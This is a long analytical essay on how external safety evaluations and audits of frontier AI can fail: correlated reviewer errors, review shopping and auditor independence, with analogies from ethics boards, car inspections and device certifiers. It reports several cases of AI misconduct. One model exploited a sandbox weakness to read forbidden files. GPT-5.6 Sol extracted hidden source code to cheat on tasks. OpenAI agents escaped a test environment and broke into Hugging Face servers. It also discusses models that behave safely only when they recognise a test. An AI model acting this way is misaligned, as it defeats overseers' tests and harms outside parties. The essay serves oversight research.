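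### Dangers that tests of the model cannot reveal

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. This one dealt with scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that to do severe harm by scheming, a model would need stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. It used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked these abilities.

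*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside examination of the argument. Six reviewers from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, the nonprofit SaferAI and City St George's, University of London, spent about four person-months on it. They used Assurance 2.0, a method Bloomfield helped develop, to break the safety case down into claims, arguments and evidence and look for doubts that could overturn its conclusion. Each reviewer first read the case alone, to avoid groupthink. The team then tried to show that the system was unsafe, to offset the developer's tendency to look for confirmation.

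The reviewers found that the tests covered less than their number suggested, because nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness essentially checked whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task. The reviewers also disputed the premise that severe harm requires great stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone having to hide anything. A gate that tests only for scheming would pass a model capable of causing similar damage by mistake. The reviewers' other main example is weaker, because the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through a software error in 2012, and the reviewers themselves set the threshold for severe financial harm at $1 billion.

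The review then describes four ways in which evidence about the product alone can fail to support a release:

1. The model changes. Developers keep updating their models, and test results for one version don't guarantee anything about the next. Someone has to control the changes and repeat the tests.
2. The test equipment is unreliable. It may contain errors, or a model already at work inside the company may have tampered with it, since the equipment is itself software.
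3. The organisation gives way. Good test results don't ensure that a company will keep up its oversight when competitors are catching up, or that anyone has the authority to say no.
4. The people are not up to the job. Staff may lack the necessary skills, or work in a culture that discourages them from reporting problems. The reviewers point out that DeepMind itself called some of its thresholds "somewhat arbitrary".

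These add four columns to the table, and testing the submitted model more often would fill few of them. Ten evaluators, each with its own equipment, would reduce only the second problem. Brundage and colleagues likewise want auditors to examine a company's computing hardware and governance as well as its models. The reviewers go further and consider any one of the four problems enough to undermine confidence in a release. That seems too strong for a small, well-documented update, but it is reasonable for a company where nobody can overrule the product team.

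DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft. Its original paper had raised some of the same doubts, including that people might trust an AI system more than a human colleague and supervise it less, but DeepMind expected its argument to hold in the near future. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or had meant it only as research, so they judged it by the stricter standard for a release decision. They worked from published documents, so some of what they found missing may exist inside DeepMind. METR (2026) had better access when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, because Anthropic gave it an unredacted version.

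### Specialists or a second look

Specialists should make fewer errors in their own field. The AI Security Institute has found that quick automated tests often miss the upper limit of a model's hacking ability, so it also has teams of security and AI experts probe models by hand. Limited time is another reason to specialise. NPR quotes Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, as saying that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. An evaluator that divides ten days among three dangers has about three days for each.

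The case for overlap is that a second evaluator can catch what the first one missed. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the British institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Some of those models were still in development, so their makers might have found some of the gaps later anyway, but probably not all of them. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, one of Anthropic's partners saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox to read files it should not have reached. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity.

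The case for giving each danger to one specialist is stronger when generalists share more of their errors, because a second generalist is then less likely to catch what the first one missed. Suppose three evaluators have to cover three dangers, and a generalist who checks for all three misses 30% of the dangerous systems in each field. If the generalists' errors are independent, the three together miss 0.30³, or 2.7%, and a specialist working alone would have to miss less than that to do better. If they all miss the same systems, they still miss 30% together, and a specialist who misses 20% does better.

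Overlap also stops more safe systems, because three generalists run nine tests between them and three specialists run only three. If each test wrongly stops 5% of safe systems and the errors are independent, the generalists stop 37% of safe systems and the specialists stop 14%.

A mixed arrangement has one specialist for each danger and one generalist who covers all three. If a specialist misses 10% of the systems that pose its danger and the generalist misses 30%, together they miss 3% when their errors are independent and at most 10% when they are not. This is nearly as good as three generalists when errors are independent, and much better in the worst case, when they overlap completely. The mixed arrangement stops about 26% of safe systems, but it needs a fourth evaluator.

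The developer can act as the generalist, since its review already covers most dangers. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported five hacking evaluations alongside the British institute's tests on a practice network. If only one more specialist is available, by this arithmetic it is more useful testing for a danger that nobody tests for, unless that danger is much rarer or less harmful than the others.

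## When one approval is enough: choosing among reviewers

So far, any gate that detected the danger could stop the release. Suppose the law instead requires only one certificate, which the developer can get from A, B or C. All three test for the same danger, with their original false-approval rates of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.10. A developer rejected by one reviewer can take the same system to the next.

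A dangerous system now stays off the market only if all three reviewers catch it. A does so with probability 0.50, B with 0.80 and C with 0.90. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them approves the system is

1 − (0.50 × 0.80 × 0.90) = 0.64.

For any number of independent reviewers with false-approval rates *a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ, the formula is

1 − (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) … (1 − *a*ₙ).

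The share of dangerous systems released can never fall below the weakest reviewer's approval rate, here 0.50, because A approves half of all dangerous systems and no other reviewer can cancel its approval. Adding strict reviewers doesn't lower this share. A second copy of C would raise it from 0.64 to 0.68, because the developer would have one more chance at approval.

If 100 of 1,000 candidates are dangerous, this arrangement releases 64 of them along with 899 safe systems, so about 6.6% of released systems are dangerous. When A alone decided, the share was 5.5%. Adding B and C as alternatives to A releases 44 more safe systems and 14 more dangerous ones.

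Shared errors weaken a chain, but they help here. If B and C approve only dangerous systems that A would approve anyway, the rate is 0.50. It reaches its maximum of 0.80 if no two reviewers approve the same dangerous system.

The weakest gate, A, is also the one most worth improving. Halving A's false-approval rate lowers the overall rate from 0.64 to 0.46, while halving C's lowers it only to 0.62. Closing A lowers the overall rate to 0.28.

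Most of the harm comes from the developer's freedom to choose reviewers. If developers picked a reviewer at random and accepted the verdict, they would release 27% of dangerous systems, the average of the three rates. The figure rises to 50% if they all go to A, the reviewer most likely to approve, and stop there, and to 64% if they keep trying other reviewers after a rejection. Both practices are forms of review shopping.

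### Trying the same gate again

A developer doesn't need a lenient reviewer if a strict one allows repeated attempts. C approves a dangerous system with probability 0.10. If five attempts give independent results, at least one succeeds with probability

1 − 0.90⁵ = 0.41.

After seven attempts the probability is 0.52, so a gate that catches 90% of dangerous systems has become slightly more lenient than A.

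Whether real attempts are independent depends on why the reviewer makes mistakes. Some mistakes happen by chance, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, graders disagree, and a reviewer may draw new questions from a larger set. A dangerous system then has a new chance of approval with every attempt. But if C misses the danger because its questions never touch on it, C approves the same 10% of systems every time. Mistakes at real gates are probably partly random and partly repeated.

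A developer can also, in effect, submit a model repeatedly through a single application, for example by testing five nearly identical versions and showing the reviewer only the best result.

Resubmitting a system after a real repair differs from resubmitting it unchanged, because the reviewer then judges a different system. Of 100 dangerous systems, C rejects 90. If developers resubmit all 90 unchanged, and the results are independent, C approves nine more, for a total of 19 dangerous releases. If developers instead make 60 of the 90 safe but fail to repair the other 30, C approves three of those 30, for a total of 13 dangerous releases. It also approves 48 of the 60 repaired systems, which a rule against resubmission would have kept off the market.

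A developer can also train a model on the kind of question it failed. The model then passes the test more easily but remains just as dangerous elsewhere. To distinguish this from a real repair, a reviewer needs to know what the developer changed and needs questions the developer has not seen.

### Three ethics boards and an invented device

In the United States, researchers cannot test an experimental medical device on people until an institutional review board, a kind of ethics committee, has approved the study. Universities used to run most of these boards, but independent companies have taken over a growing share of the work. A sponsor that dislikes one company's decision can submit the study to another company.

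Investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for the US Congress, tried this in 2008 and early 2009. Kutz (2009) described the test to a congressional subcommittee in *Human Subjects Research*. The investigators invented a device meant to help women heal after surgery and a company whose only address was a mailbox. They gave the device bogus specifications, kept parts of the study plan vague, and forged a CV and a medical licence for the lead researcher. The device matched several examples of "significant risk" devices from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator.

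They then searched online for independent boards and picked three with relatively light paperwork. They dealt with all three by email or fax.

The first board asked for minor edits, including a consent form that someone with a fifth-grade education could read. Its seven members then approved the study unanimously, and the minutes describe the device as "probably very safe". The investigators had falsely claimed that the FDA had cleared the device for sale. The board skipped a risk assessment because of this claim, although a quick search of the FDA's database would have shown no clearance. It also never asked for the results of the animal studies that the plan mentioned.

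A sponsor normally needs approval from both the FDA and a board before it tests a significant-risk device on people. By accepting the false claim that the device was already cleared, the board gave its own approval and also let the company bypass the FDA's.

The second board did ask for the animal results. One of its employees later called the plan "awful", and its manager worried that the device could cause infections, possibly sepsis. The third board wanted a diagram of where the surgeon would cut. A member who claimed 15 years of experience there called the plan the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board" and said the members had voted unanimously to reject it. Both boards complained that the plan lacked adequate evidence of safety.

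The GAO withdrew its application from these two boards before they did any further review, because its investigators could not answer the questions. The boards had therefore turned down a first version. A real company with some medical knowledge, honest or not, could have submitted a better one.

None of the three boards questioned the forged CV or licence. The two strict boards rejected the device because it was poorly supported, but they might have approved a more plausible one from the same fictitious researcher.

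The GAO also invented a review board and advertised it as offering "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it an application to add a clinic to an ongoing trial that involved invasive surgery, and five more companies enquired. The US health department registered the fake board and accepted it as the reviewer for the fake device company. Three employees handled about 300 registrations and 300 applications a month, and officials said they did not check whether the information was true. An applicant could therefore set up its own reviewer instead of looking for a lenient one, and the GAO pointed out that its board could have approved the GAO's own fake device.

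Koustas (2009), in *IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors*, describes what happened to Coast IRB of Colorado Springs, the board that gave its approval. The FDA found that Coast had broken several rules, including the duty to make sure that studies keep risks to their subjects as low as possible. Coast agreed to stop reviewing new studies under FDA rules and to halt enrolment in ongoing ones. Several large customers then left, and the company closed. Its closure could have affected about 300 studies and 3,000 investigators.

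The customers' departure suggests that a lenient reviewer can lose business through damage to its reputation, but only after someone has exposed its leniency. Before the test, Coast had advertised the speed of its reviews and approved studies of drugs from major pharmaceutical companies.

The GAO's test of three boards showed that a sponsor could find a lenient reviewer with little effort, and one is enough when only a single approval is required. The test provides almost no evidence of how common such boards were. Even if the GAO had drawn the three at random, one approval out of three would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 1% to 91% (95% confidence interval). It instead chose boards with light paperwork, which may also have been less careful than most. The test also relied on forgery, so it measured how boards cope with fraud, not how often real sponsors go to another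 board after a rejection.

### Inspectors who compete for customers

Vehicle inspections provide far more data. In New York State, private garages check whether cars meet emissions rules, and drivers choose the garage. The state fixes the price of the test, so garages cannot compete by charging less. They can attract drivers by passing their cars, and a loyal customer may bring in thousands of dollars a year in repairs. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

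Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million of these tests, carried out by 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. Each additional garage within 0.2 miles (about two city blocks) was associated with a rise of 0.07 percentage points in the pass rate, or 0.09 points after they adjusted for the car's model, age, mileage and neighbourhood. Only about 7% of cars failed, so by their estimate one more competitor lets through about one in every 100 cars that should fail.

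Bennett and colleagues ran several checks on whether garages in crowded areas pass more cars only because they see better cars or learn tricks from each other. Some garages serve only the vehicles of their own organisation, such as a police department or a university, so they have no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby. Competition also did not raise the pass rates of luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages.

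The most convincing evidence comes from a rule that treats older and newer cars differently. A mechanic can clear a car's stored fault codes just before the test, but this also resets several indicators that come back only after the car has driven some distance. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could pass with two indicators unset, while newer cars could have only one unset, so the trick worked better on the older cars. Each additional competitor raised the older cars' pass rate by about 0.25 percentage points and the newer cars' by almost nothing. Differences in the cars' quality would be unlikely to produce such a sharp change at model year 2001.

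The effect is small next to the total amount of cheating. Bennett and colleagues cite estimates from California, Mexico and New York that inspectors fraudulently pass between 20% and 50% of the cars that should fail. Competition from nearby garages accounts for only a few percentage points of this, although that may understate the effect, since a garage with no rival within two blocks may still have one half a mile away. A garage's first competitor had about three times the effect of the average one.

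Stricter rules don't solve the problem if inspectors can work around them. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder studied what happened when a state tightened its emissions standards. More than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately after the change. Inspectors had responded to the stricter cut-off by changing the scores.

Evidence from car inspections in Chile suggests a remedy. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities*, found that inspectors began to misreport results as soon as they had competitors. Giving each local market to a single inspection company lowered approval rates and permanently cut emissions, without making the service worse. Companies still competed beforehand to win the market, but no longer for each driver, so a driver with a dirty car could not switch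 to another local company.

#### Breast implants and an invented hip

European rules for medical devices come closer to a safety review of a complex product. A manufacturer of a higher-risk device needs a certificate from a "notified body", an organisation that a national government has authorised to assess devices. The manufacturer chooses and pays one of dozens of these bodies, and the certificate allows it to sell the device throughout the EU. A country with strict certifiers must therefore also admit devices that a more lenient certifier in another country has approved.

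The best-known failure involved the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which for years filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical grade it had declared. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, had approved its quality system. PIP knew when the auditors were coming and hid the evidence. By the time French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices themselves, though they had to act on signs of a problem.

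PIP is a weak example of review shopping, because it deceived its certifier and so did not need to find a lenient one. The case still shows how much depends on a single approval, since no second reviewer had to agree before the implants went on sale across Europe.

The hip-implant case is closer to the GAO's test. In 2012 the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph* sent reporters to European certifiers with an invented metal-on-metal hip. It was modelled on the ASR, an implant that DePuy had recalled two years earlier because too many patients needed another operation. A Czech certifier was willing to approve the invented hip. The reporters were looking for lenient certifiers, so their findings don't measure how lenient the average one was, but a manufacturer with a bad product would have looked for the same ones.

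The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation restricts shopping among certifiers. A manufacturer may not apply to two certifiers at once for the same assessment. When it applies, it must disclose any earlier refusal and any application it withdrew before a decision, and certifiers must tell each other about withdrawn applications. The manufacturer can still go to another certifier after a rejection, but that certifier will know about the rejection. This makes it harder to win approval by chance, provided the new certifier reads the earlier findings and takes them seriously.

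### Who chooses and pays the auditors of AI

AI developers have much the same freedom as device manufacturers, though they do not yet need the certificate. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The one-page accord describes four layers of control, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Companies monitor their models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether these controls work, and a committee of the board receives the reports.

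Under the accord, each company finds its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it neither sets up a common, government-appointed auditor nor prescribes a testing method. The companies will meet to develop standards themselves. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord at length, and none of the four layers in that text covers what happens if a company replaces an auditor whose findings it dislikes.

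In December the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, in the White House's words, quoted in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The word "hire" suggests that the companies will pay the auditors as well as choose them. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the companies promise to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. An auditor hired on 31 December would start work a month before the company must have standards for the auditor to check. The pledges remain voluntary, and a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

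On 16 November, before the deadline, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the accord. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will look at alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) and monitoring. Transluce will search for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

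The four organisations mostly study different questions, so OpenAI cannot simply use a favourable report from one to cancel an unfavourable report from another. The arrangement therefore looks more like the division of labour described earlier than a choice among reviewers. But OpenAI has a say in how each review works. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases the company approves individual members of the research teams and chooses which employees they may speak to, and that it offers each organisation different terms. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers all four credible but argues that the arrangement falls short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the access of an employee.

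Both criticisms seem fair. OpenAI chose well-regarded organisations, which suggests it wasn't looking for the most lenient ones. But a company that approves the people doing the review and limits what they see can weaken a strict reviewer's test, which reduces its need for a lenient reviewer.

The firm Stan Ventures writes in a blog post that OpenAI compensates outside assessors with money or subsidised computing time, and that the amount never depends on whether the results are favourable. Assessors therefore can't earn a higher fee by reporting good results, but they still have a reason to be lenient if they want to be hired again. The same incentive tempted the New York garages, which got the same fee whether a car passed or failed but wanted the customer's future business.

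Anthropic has sorted its evaluators into three tiers, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). In the top tier, six METR researchers have laptops, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk staff. METR can publish its assessments without the company's consent. Anthropic can require it to redact information in a few predefined categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Evaluators in the middle tier may also publish without consent but have less access. In the lowest tier, organisations such as SecureBio do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

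Anthropic says evaluators of frontier models should be economically and operationally independent of the company they evaluate. But it decides who enters which tier. It also works with the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and a large consultancy may hope to sell a developer other services.

Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning millions in consulting fees from it, and ignored signs of fraud. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, use the case to argue that developers should not pay their assessors directly. Many assessors are small, so losing one developer's contract could hurt them badly. Some employ people who still own shares in a developer or may want to work for one later.

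#### Licensed auditors and a common fund

Several members of the US Congress have proposed that the government license "independent verification organisations", private companies that check AI developers' safety claims and procedures. The best-known bill, the FRONTIER Act, would also let the Commerce Department restrict dangerous models. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the Washington think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) notes that the developers would pay these organisations, which could become rubber stamps if the system is badly designed.

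Licensing could reduce that danger by setting a minimum standard for reviewers. In the invented example, a licensing body that refused A would cut the false-approval rate from 0.64 to 0.28, even if developers could still choose between B and C. The body would first have to identify A as weak, perhaps by sending auditors a model with a planted flaw, much as the GAO sent out its device. But a list of approved reviewers can lend credibility to anyone who fills in the form, as the health department's registry of ethics boards suggests. Representatives of one of the boards that had rejected the device told the GAO that the fake company had gained credibility from the approval number the department had issued to it.

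Koivula and Tlaie want to stop developers from choosing their own assessors. The large AI companies would pay into a common fund, perhaps 0.05% of what they invest in general-purpose AI, or $10–50 million for a leading company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, select the assessors and pay them. Assessors would rotate so that none worked with the same developer for too long.

By the earlier arithmetic, if a fund assigned reviewers at random and developers had to accept them, the false-approval rate would fall from 0.64 to 0.27 with the same reviewers. If the fund always assigned the strictest reviewer, the rate would be 0.10. A later section describes an experiment with auditors' pay in India that tested a similar idea. Rotating reviewers without the fund could backfire, because each change would give the developer another chance to pick a more lenient one.

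Companies would still provide most of the money, and they could pressure the fund as a group, for example by threatening to leave if its assessors were too strict. Koivula and Tlaie also cite the German TÜV inspection associations as a model of trusted outside review, but TÜV Rheinland's history with PIP suggests that an inspector's age and reputation are not enough to ensure reliable review.

### Would competition make AI auditors better or more lenient?

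There are good arguments for a competitive market. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, says that few organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely, and that those few structure their assessments differently because there are no technical standards. New firms could add capacity and try out better methods. Sexton argues that private auditors might protect decisions from political pressure and keep up with models that appear every few months, whereas agencies can take years. A single official reviewer could also make the same mistake every time, and a developer whose safe model was wrongly rejected would have no one else to turn to.

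The fear of leniency rests on evidence from garages and device certifiers, but AI audits differ from car inspections in ways that could make leniency either less or more likely. A driver bears almost none of the harm from a dirty exhaust, so drivers want little more than a pass. An AI developer may face lawsuits and lose customers if its model causes a disaster, which gives it some reason to want an honest audit. But a garage has hundreds of customers, while an AI auditor may have only a few very large ones, and losing one would cost the auditor far more than losing a driver costs a garage.

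Bond ratings are perhaps a better comparison, since a few agencies also judge large clients that pay them, and publish the results. Bennett and colleagues cite Becker and Milbourn (2011), who found that ratings rose after a third agency entered the market. Publishing the ratings evidently did not prevent this, even though the agencies had reputations to protect.

Auditors would have a reason to compete on strictness if insurers, large customers or governments could tell a thorough audit from a superficial one and rewarded developers for the thorough kind. At present they would find it difficult to tell the difference, because the assessments follow no common standard and some evaluators cannot publish freely. Until this changes, it seems safer for auditors to compete for the right to audit a developer over several years, as in Chile, than to compete to approve each new model.

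How to fund evaluators is also an open question. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes them as mostly small nonprofits, and quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University: "To a degree, the problem, as always, is money." An organisation funded by donations has less reason to please a developer, but it may not grow fast enough to meet the sudden demand.

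There seems to be no documented case of review shopping in AI, where a developer takes a model to a second evaluator because a first one rejected it. This is only weakly reassuring, because developers generally don't need an outside evaluator's approval to release a model. They can ignore an unwelcome finding instead of looking for a more lenient reviewer. In New York, by contrast, a driver had to get a pass from somebody. If governments or insurers begin to require an auditor's approval, AI developers will have an incentive to shop for it too.

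Shopping for evaluators would also be hard to detect when an evaluator needs the company's permission to publish. If an evaluator in the lowest tier found a serious problem, Anthropic could refuse permission and hire someone else for the next model, and outsiders might see only the second evaluator's report. METR could publish such a finding without permission, before Anthropic replaced it.

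## How gates influence one another: shared evidence, deference and reduced effort

A developer that needs every approval cannot escape a rejection by going to another reviewer. But the reviewers may all miss the same danger, and each may look less closely because it expects the others to catch what it misses. Shared mistakes can push the chain's false-approval rate above the 0.01 that independent gates would achieve, but never above 0.10, the rate of the strictest gate. Reduced care can push it above 0.10, because it raises the strictest gate's own rate.

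### Gates that fail together

Suppose that for 30% of dangerous systems the three invented gates rise and fall together. Any of these systems that gets past C also gets past B, and any that gets past B also gets past A, so all three approve 10% of them. For the other 70% the gates err independently and all approve 1%. The chain's false-approval rate is then

0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.037,

almost four times the independent figure.

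Of this 0.037 rate, 0.030 comes from systems on which the gates fail together, and extra gates do little to reduce that shared part. A fourth gate with a false-approval rate of 0.50 would halve the rate of an independent chain, but here it lowers the rate only to 0.0335 because it doesn't reduce the shared part. Even a hundred more gates could not bring the rate below 0.030 unless one of them were stricter than C. Reducing the overlap from 30% to 15% would lower the rate to 0.0235 with the original three gates.

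Testing a gate on its own doesn't reveal the overlap. Tested alone, C misses 10% of dangerous systems. In the chain, C matters only for the 13% of dangerous systems that A and B have both approved, and it misses 28% of those, or 3.7% of all dangerous systems. C works as well as before, but it misses a larger share because the systems that reach it are hard for every gate to catch.

If the gates also agree on 30% of the safe systems, the chain approves 72% of safe systems instead of 68%. In the pool of 1,000 candidates, 100 of them dangerous, the dangerous share of releases rises from 0.16% to 0.57%.

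### How often language models make the same mistakes

The 30% is invented, and nobody has measured the corresponding figure for real safety gates. Li and Hai measured something similar for language models that act as reviewers, in the study of voting rules described earlier. Their model gives each reviewer *i* a danger score with two parts:

*Z*ᵢ = √*ρ* × *W* + √(1 − *ρ*) × *ε*ᵢ.

Each reviewer's score combines a part *W* that all reviewers share, for instance because they all read the same misleading document, and a part *ε*ᵢ that belongs to reviewer *i* alone. Both parts are random draws from a standard bell curve, and the reviewer approves if the score is below a cut-off. The correlation *ρ* sets the weight of the shared part. At *ρ* = 0 the reviewers err independently, and as *ρ* approaches 1 a panel of identical reviewers behaves like a single reviewer. The correlation may differ between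 good and bad items.

Li and Hai prove that in this model the chance of a unanimous false approval rises steadily with the correlation among bad items. To measure this correlation, they collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models, 20 of them with open weights. Each model judged every item once with randomness minimised and three times with some randomness.

Asking the same model again added almost nothing. The median correlation between its answers was 1.00, and a majority of three answers was barely better than one. Answers from open-weight models of different families were less correlated, but the correlations still averaged about 0.58 for good items and 0.60 for bad ones. Using a different developer's model also did not guarantee independence. After adjusting for ability and type of task, Li and Hai could not establish that models from the same family shared more errors on bad items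 than models from different families.

If A, B and C had a correlation of 0.6, their chain would approve about 5.7% of dangerous systems in this model, nearly six times the rate if they were independent. Correlation also limits how much adding reviewers can improve a majority vote. At the same correlation, if each reviewer is wrong 20% of the time, even an infinitely large panel is wrong about 14% of the time.

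Li and Hai point out that when reviewers share more errors on bad items than on good ones, a unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than a split vote. For example, ten reviewers might each independently approve 90% of safe systems. All ten might also approve the same fifth of dangerous systems, while each independently approves 10% of the rest. Ten approvals would then be only 1.7 times as likely for a safe system as for a dangerous one. Nine approvals and one rejection would be tens of millions of times as likely for a safe system, because the rejection rules out the dangerous systems that all ten approve.

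These correlations apply directly where evaluators use language models to grade test results or read transcripts. A second model that checks the first one's grading will probably miss many of the same things. The correlations are much weaker evidence about institutions. The models all received the same short item and answered yes or no, whereas an institution can design its own test, ask the developer for more data or spend another week on a suspicious result. That should make its errors less like those of its peers. But institutions can also share errors for reasons the experiment left out, such as hiring from the same small field or depending on the same company for access. The figure for institutions could therefore be higher or lower than 0.6.

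### Where AI reviewers get the same errors

Outside evaluators get most of their information about a model from its developer. For METR's June review of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026), OpenAI provided remote access to the final model and to a version without safeguards. It also supplied the model's unedited written reasoning, a set-up guide for outside assessors, and answers to a questionnaire. Other evaluators who rely on the same guide and answers will inherit any mistakes in them. The review was covered by a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's published summary. Such terms can keep evaluators from learning what others have found.

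OpenAI says that since GPT-4 it has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models before release. If a company sends the same early version to five evaluators and then trains the model further, none of them has tested the version the public gets. METR had the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so this problem did not arise in that case.

The newer agreements at least let readers see some of the gaps. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research may not publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so later reviewers know what to examine even if they don't yet have access.

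Reviewers also share errors when they use the same benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. A task that measures the wrong thing misleads everyone who uses it, and a model may have seen published questions during training. In a related problem, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR noticed the cheating and warned that its measurement depended heavily on how it treated it. An evaluator who looked only at scores on similar tasks would have missed the cheating.

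Models that behave differently when they recognise a test could cause the most widespread shared error. If a model acts safely whenever it thinks someone is evaluating it, every evaluator whose tests it recognises will approve it, however different their questions are. Adding more of these evaluators would make the release record look more impressive without making the release any safer.

#### Safety techniques with the same weaknesses

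A reviewer may also accept a developer's training methods as evidence that a model is safe. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether these methods fail under the same conditions. They begin with ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. The chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one in ten if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the techniques add no protection.

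Dung and Mai then check seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. Three of the techniques need few extra resources and fit today's training methods. These are learning from human feedback, learning from another AI's feedback, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. All three could fail under the same five conditions, which are very large or sudden jumps in ability, models that learn early to fake good behaviour, broad misbehaviour triggered by narrow training, tasks that are as hard to judge as to perform, and good behaviour that doesn't carry over from training to new situations. The last condition could make six of the seven techniques fail.

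Some pairs of techniques appear to share few weaknesses. One such pair is debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and a method that detects and changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. In Dung and Mai's table, the only condition that clearly threatens both is good behaviour failing to generalise. They argue that a technique with unusual weaknesses can add more to a layered defence than a more reliable one that fails under the same conditions as the others.

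Their table lists where techniques might fail but not how often, and they call the analysis exploratory. It is also inconsistent in places. For example, one technique has a person repeatedly split hard tasks into easier ones for AI helpers. It is listed as not vulnerable to deception in the table, but described as possibly vulnerable in the text. The argument is still useful to reviewers. If a developer lists four safeguards, a reviewer can ask whether the same hidden fault in the model would defeat all four.

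### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside reviewers need documents, test access and employees who will tell them what the documents leave out. A dispute at OpenAI shows how sensitive such disclosures are.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reports that METR's staff and a contractor from the nonprofit Redwood Research worked in OpenAI's offices for six days. A letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited reporting and research suggesting that OpenAI may have limited the audit. Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, had worried that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI says its head of research and safety wanted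 to keep outsiders from seeing its intellectual property.

By 1 October OpenAI had dismissed Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also spoke of a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose specific reasons or link the dismissals to contact with METR (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

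The researchers give a different account. Korbak says the only reason a manager gave, and only orally, was the way Korbak had communicated with METR. Communicating with METR was Korbak's job. Balesni says OpenAI complained about too much contact with outside safety organisations, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Wang says the stated reason was access to an executive's email, access that Wang had been given for recruiting work and had asked the company to remove.

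The most detailed account is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a republished Wall Street Journal article. After a news site published design details of an unreleased model, OpenAI looked for the source and suspected Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood contractor. Its investigators found some of the researchers had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI says it had not approved Signal for such communication, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. Greenblatt and the three researchers deny leaking confidential information.

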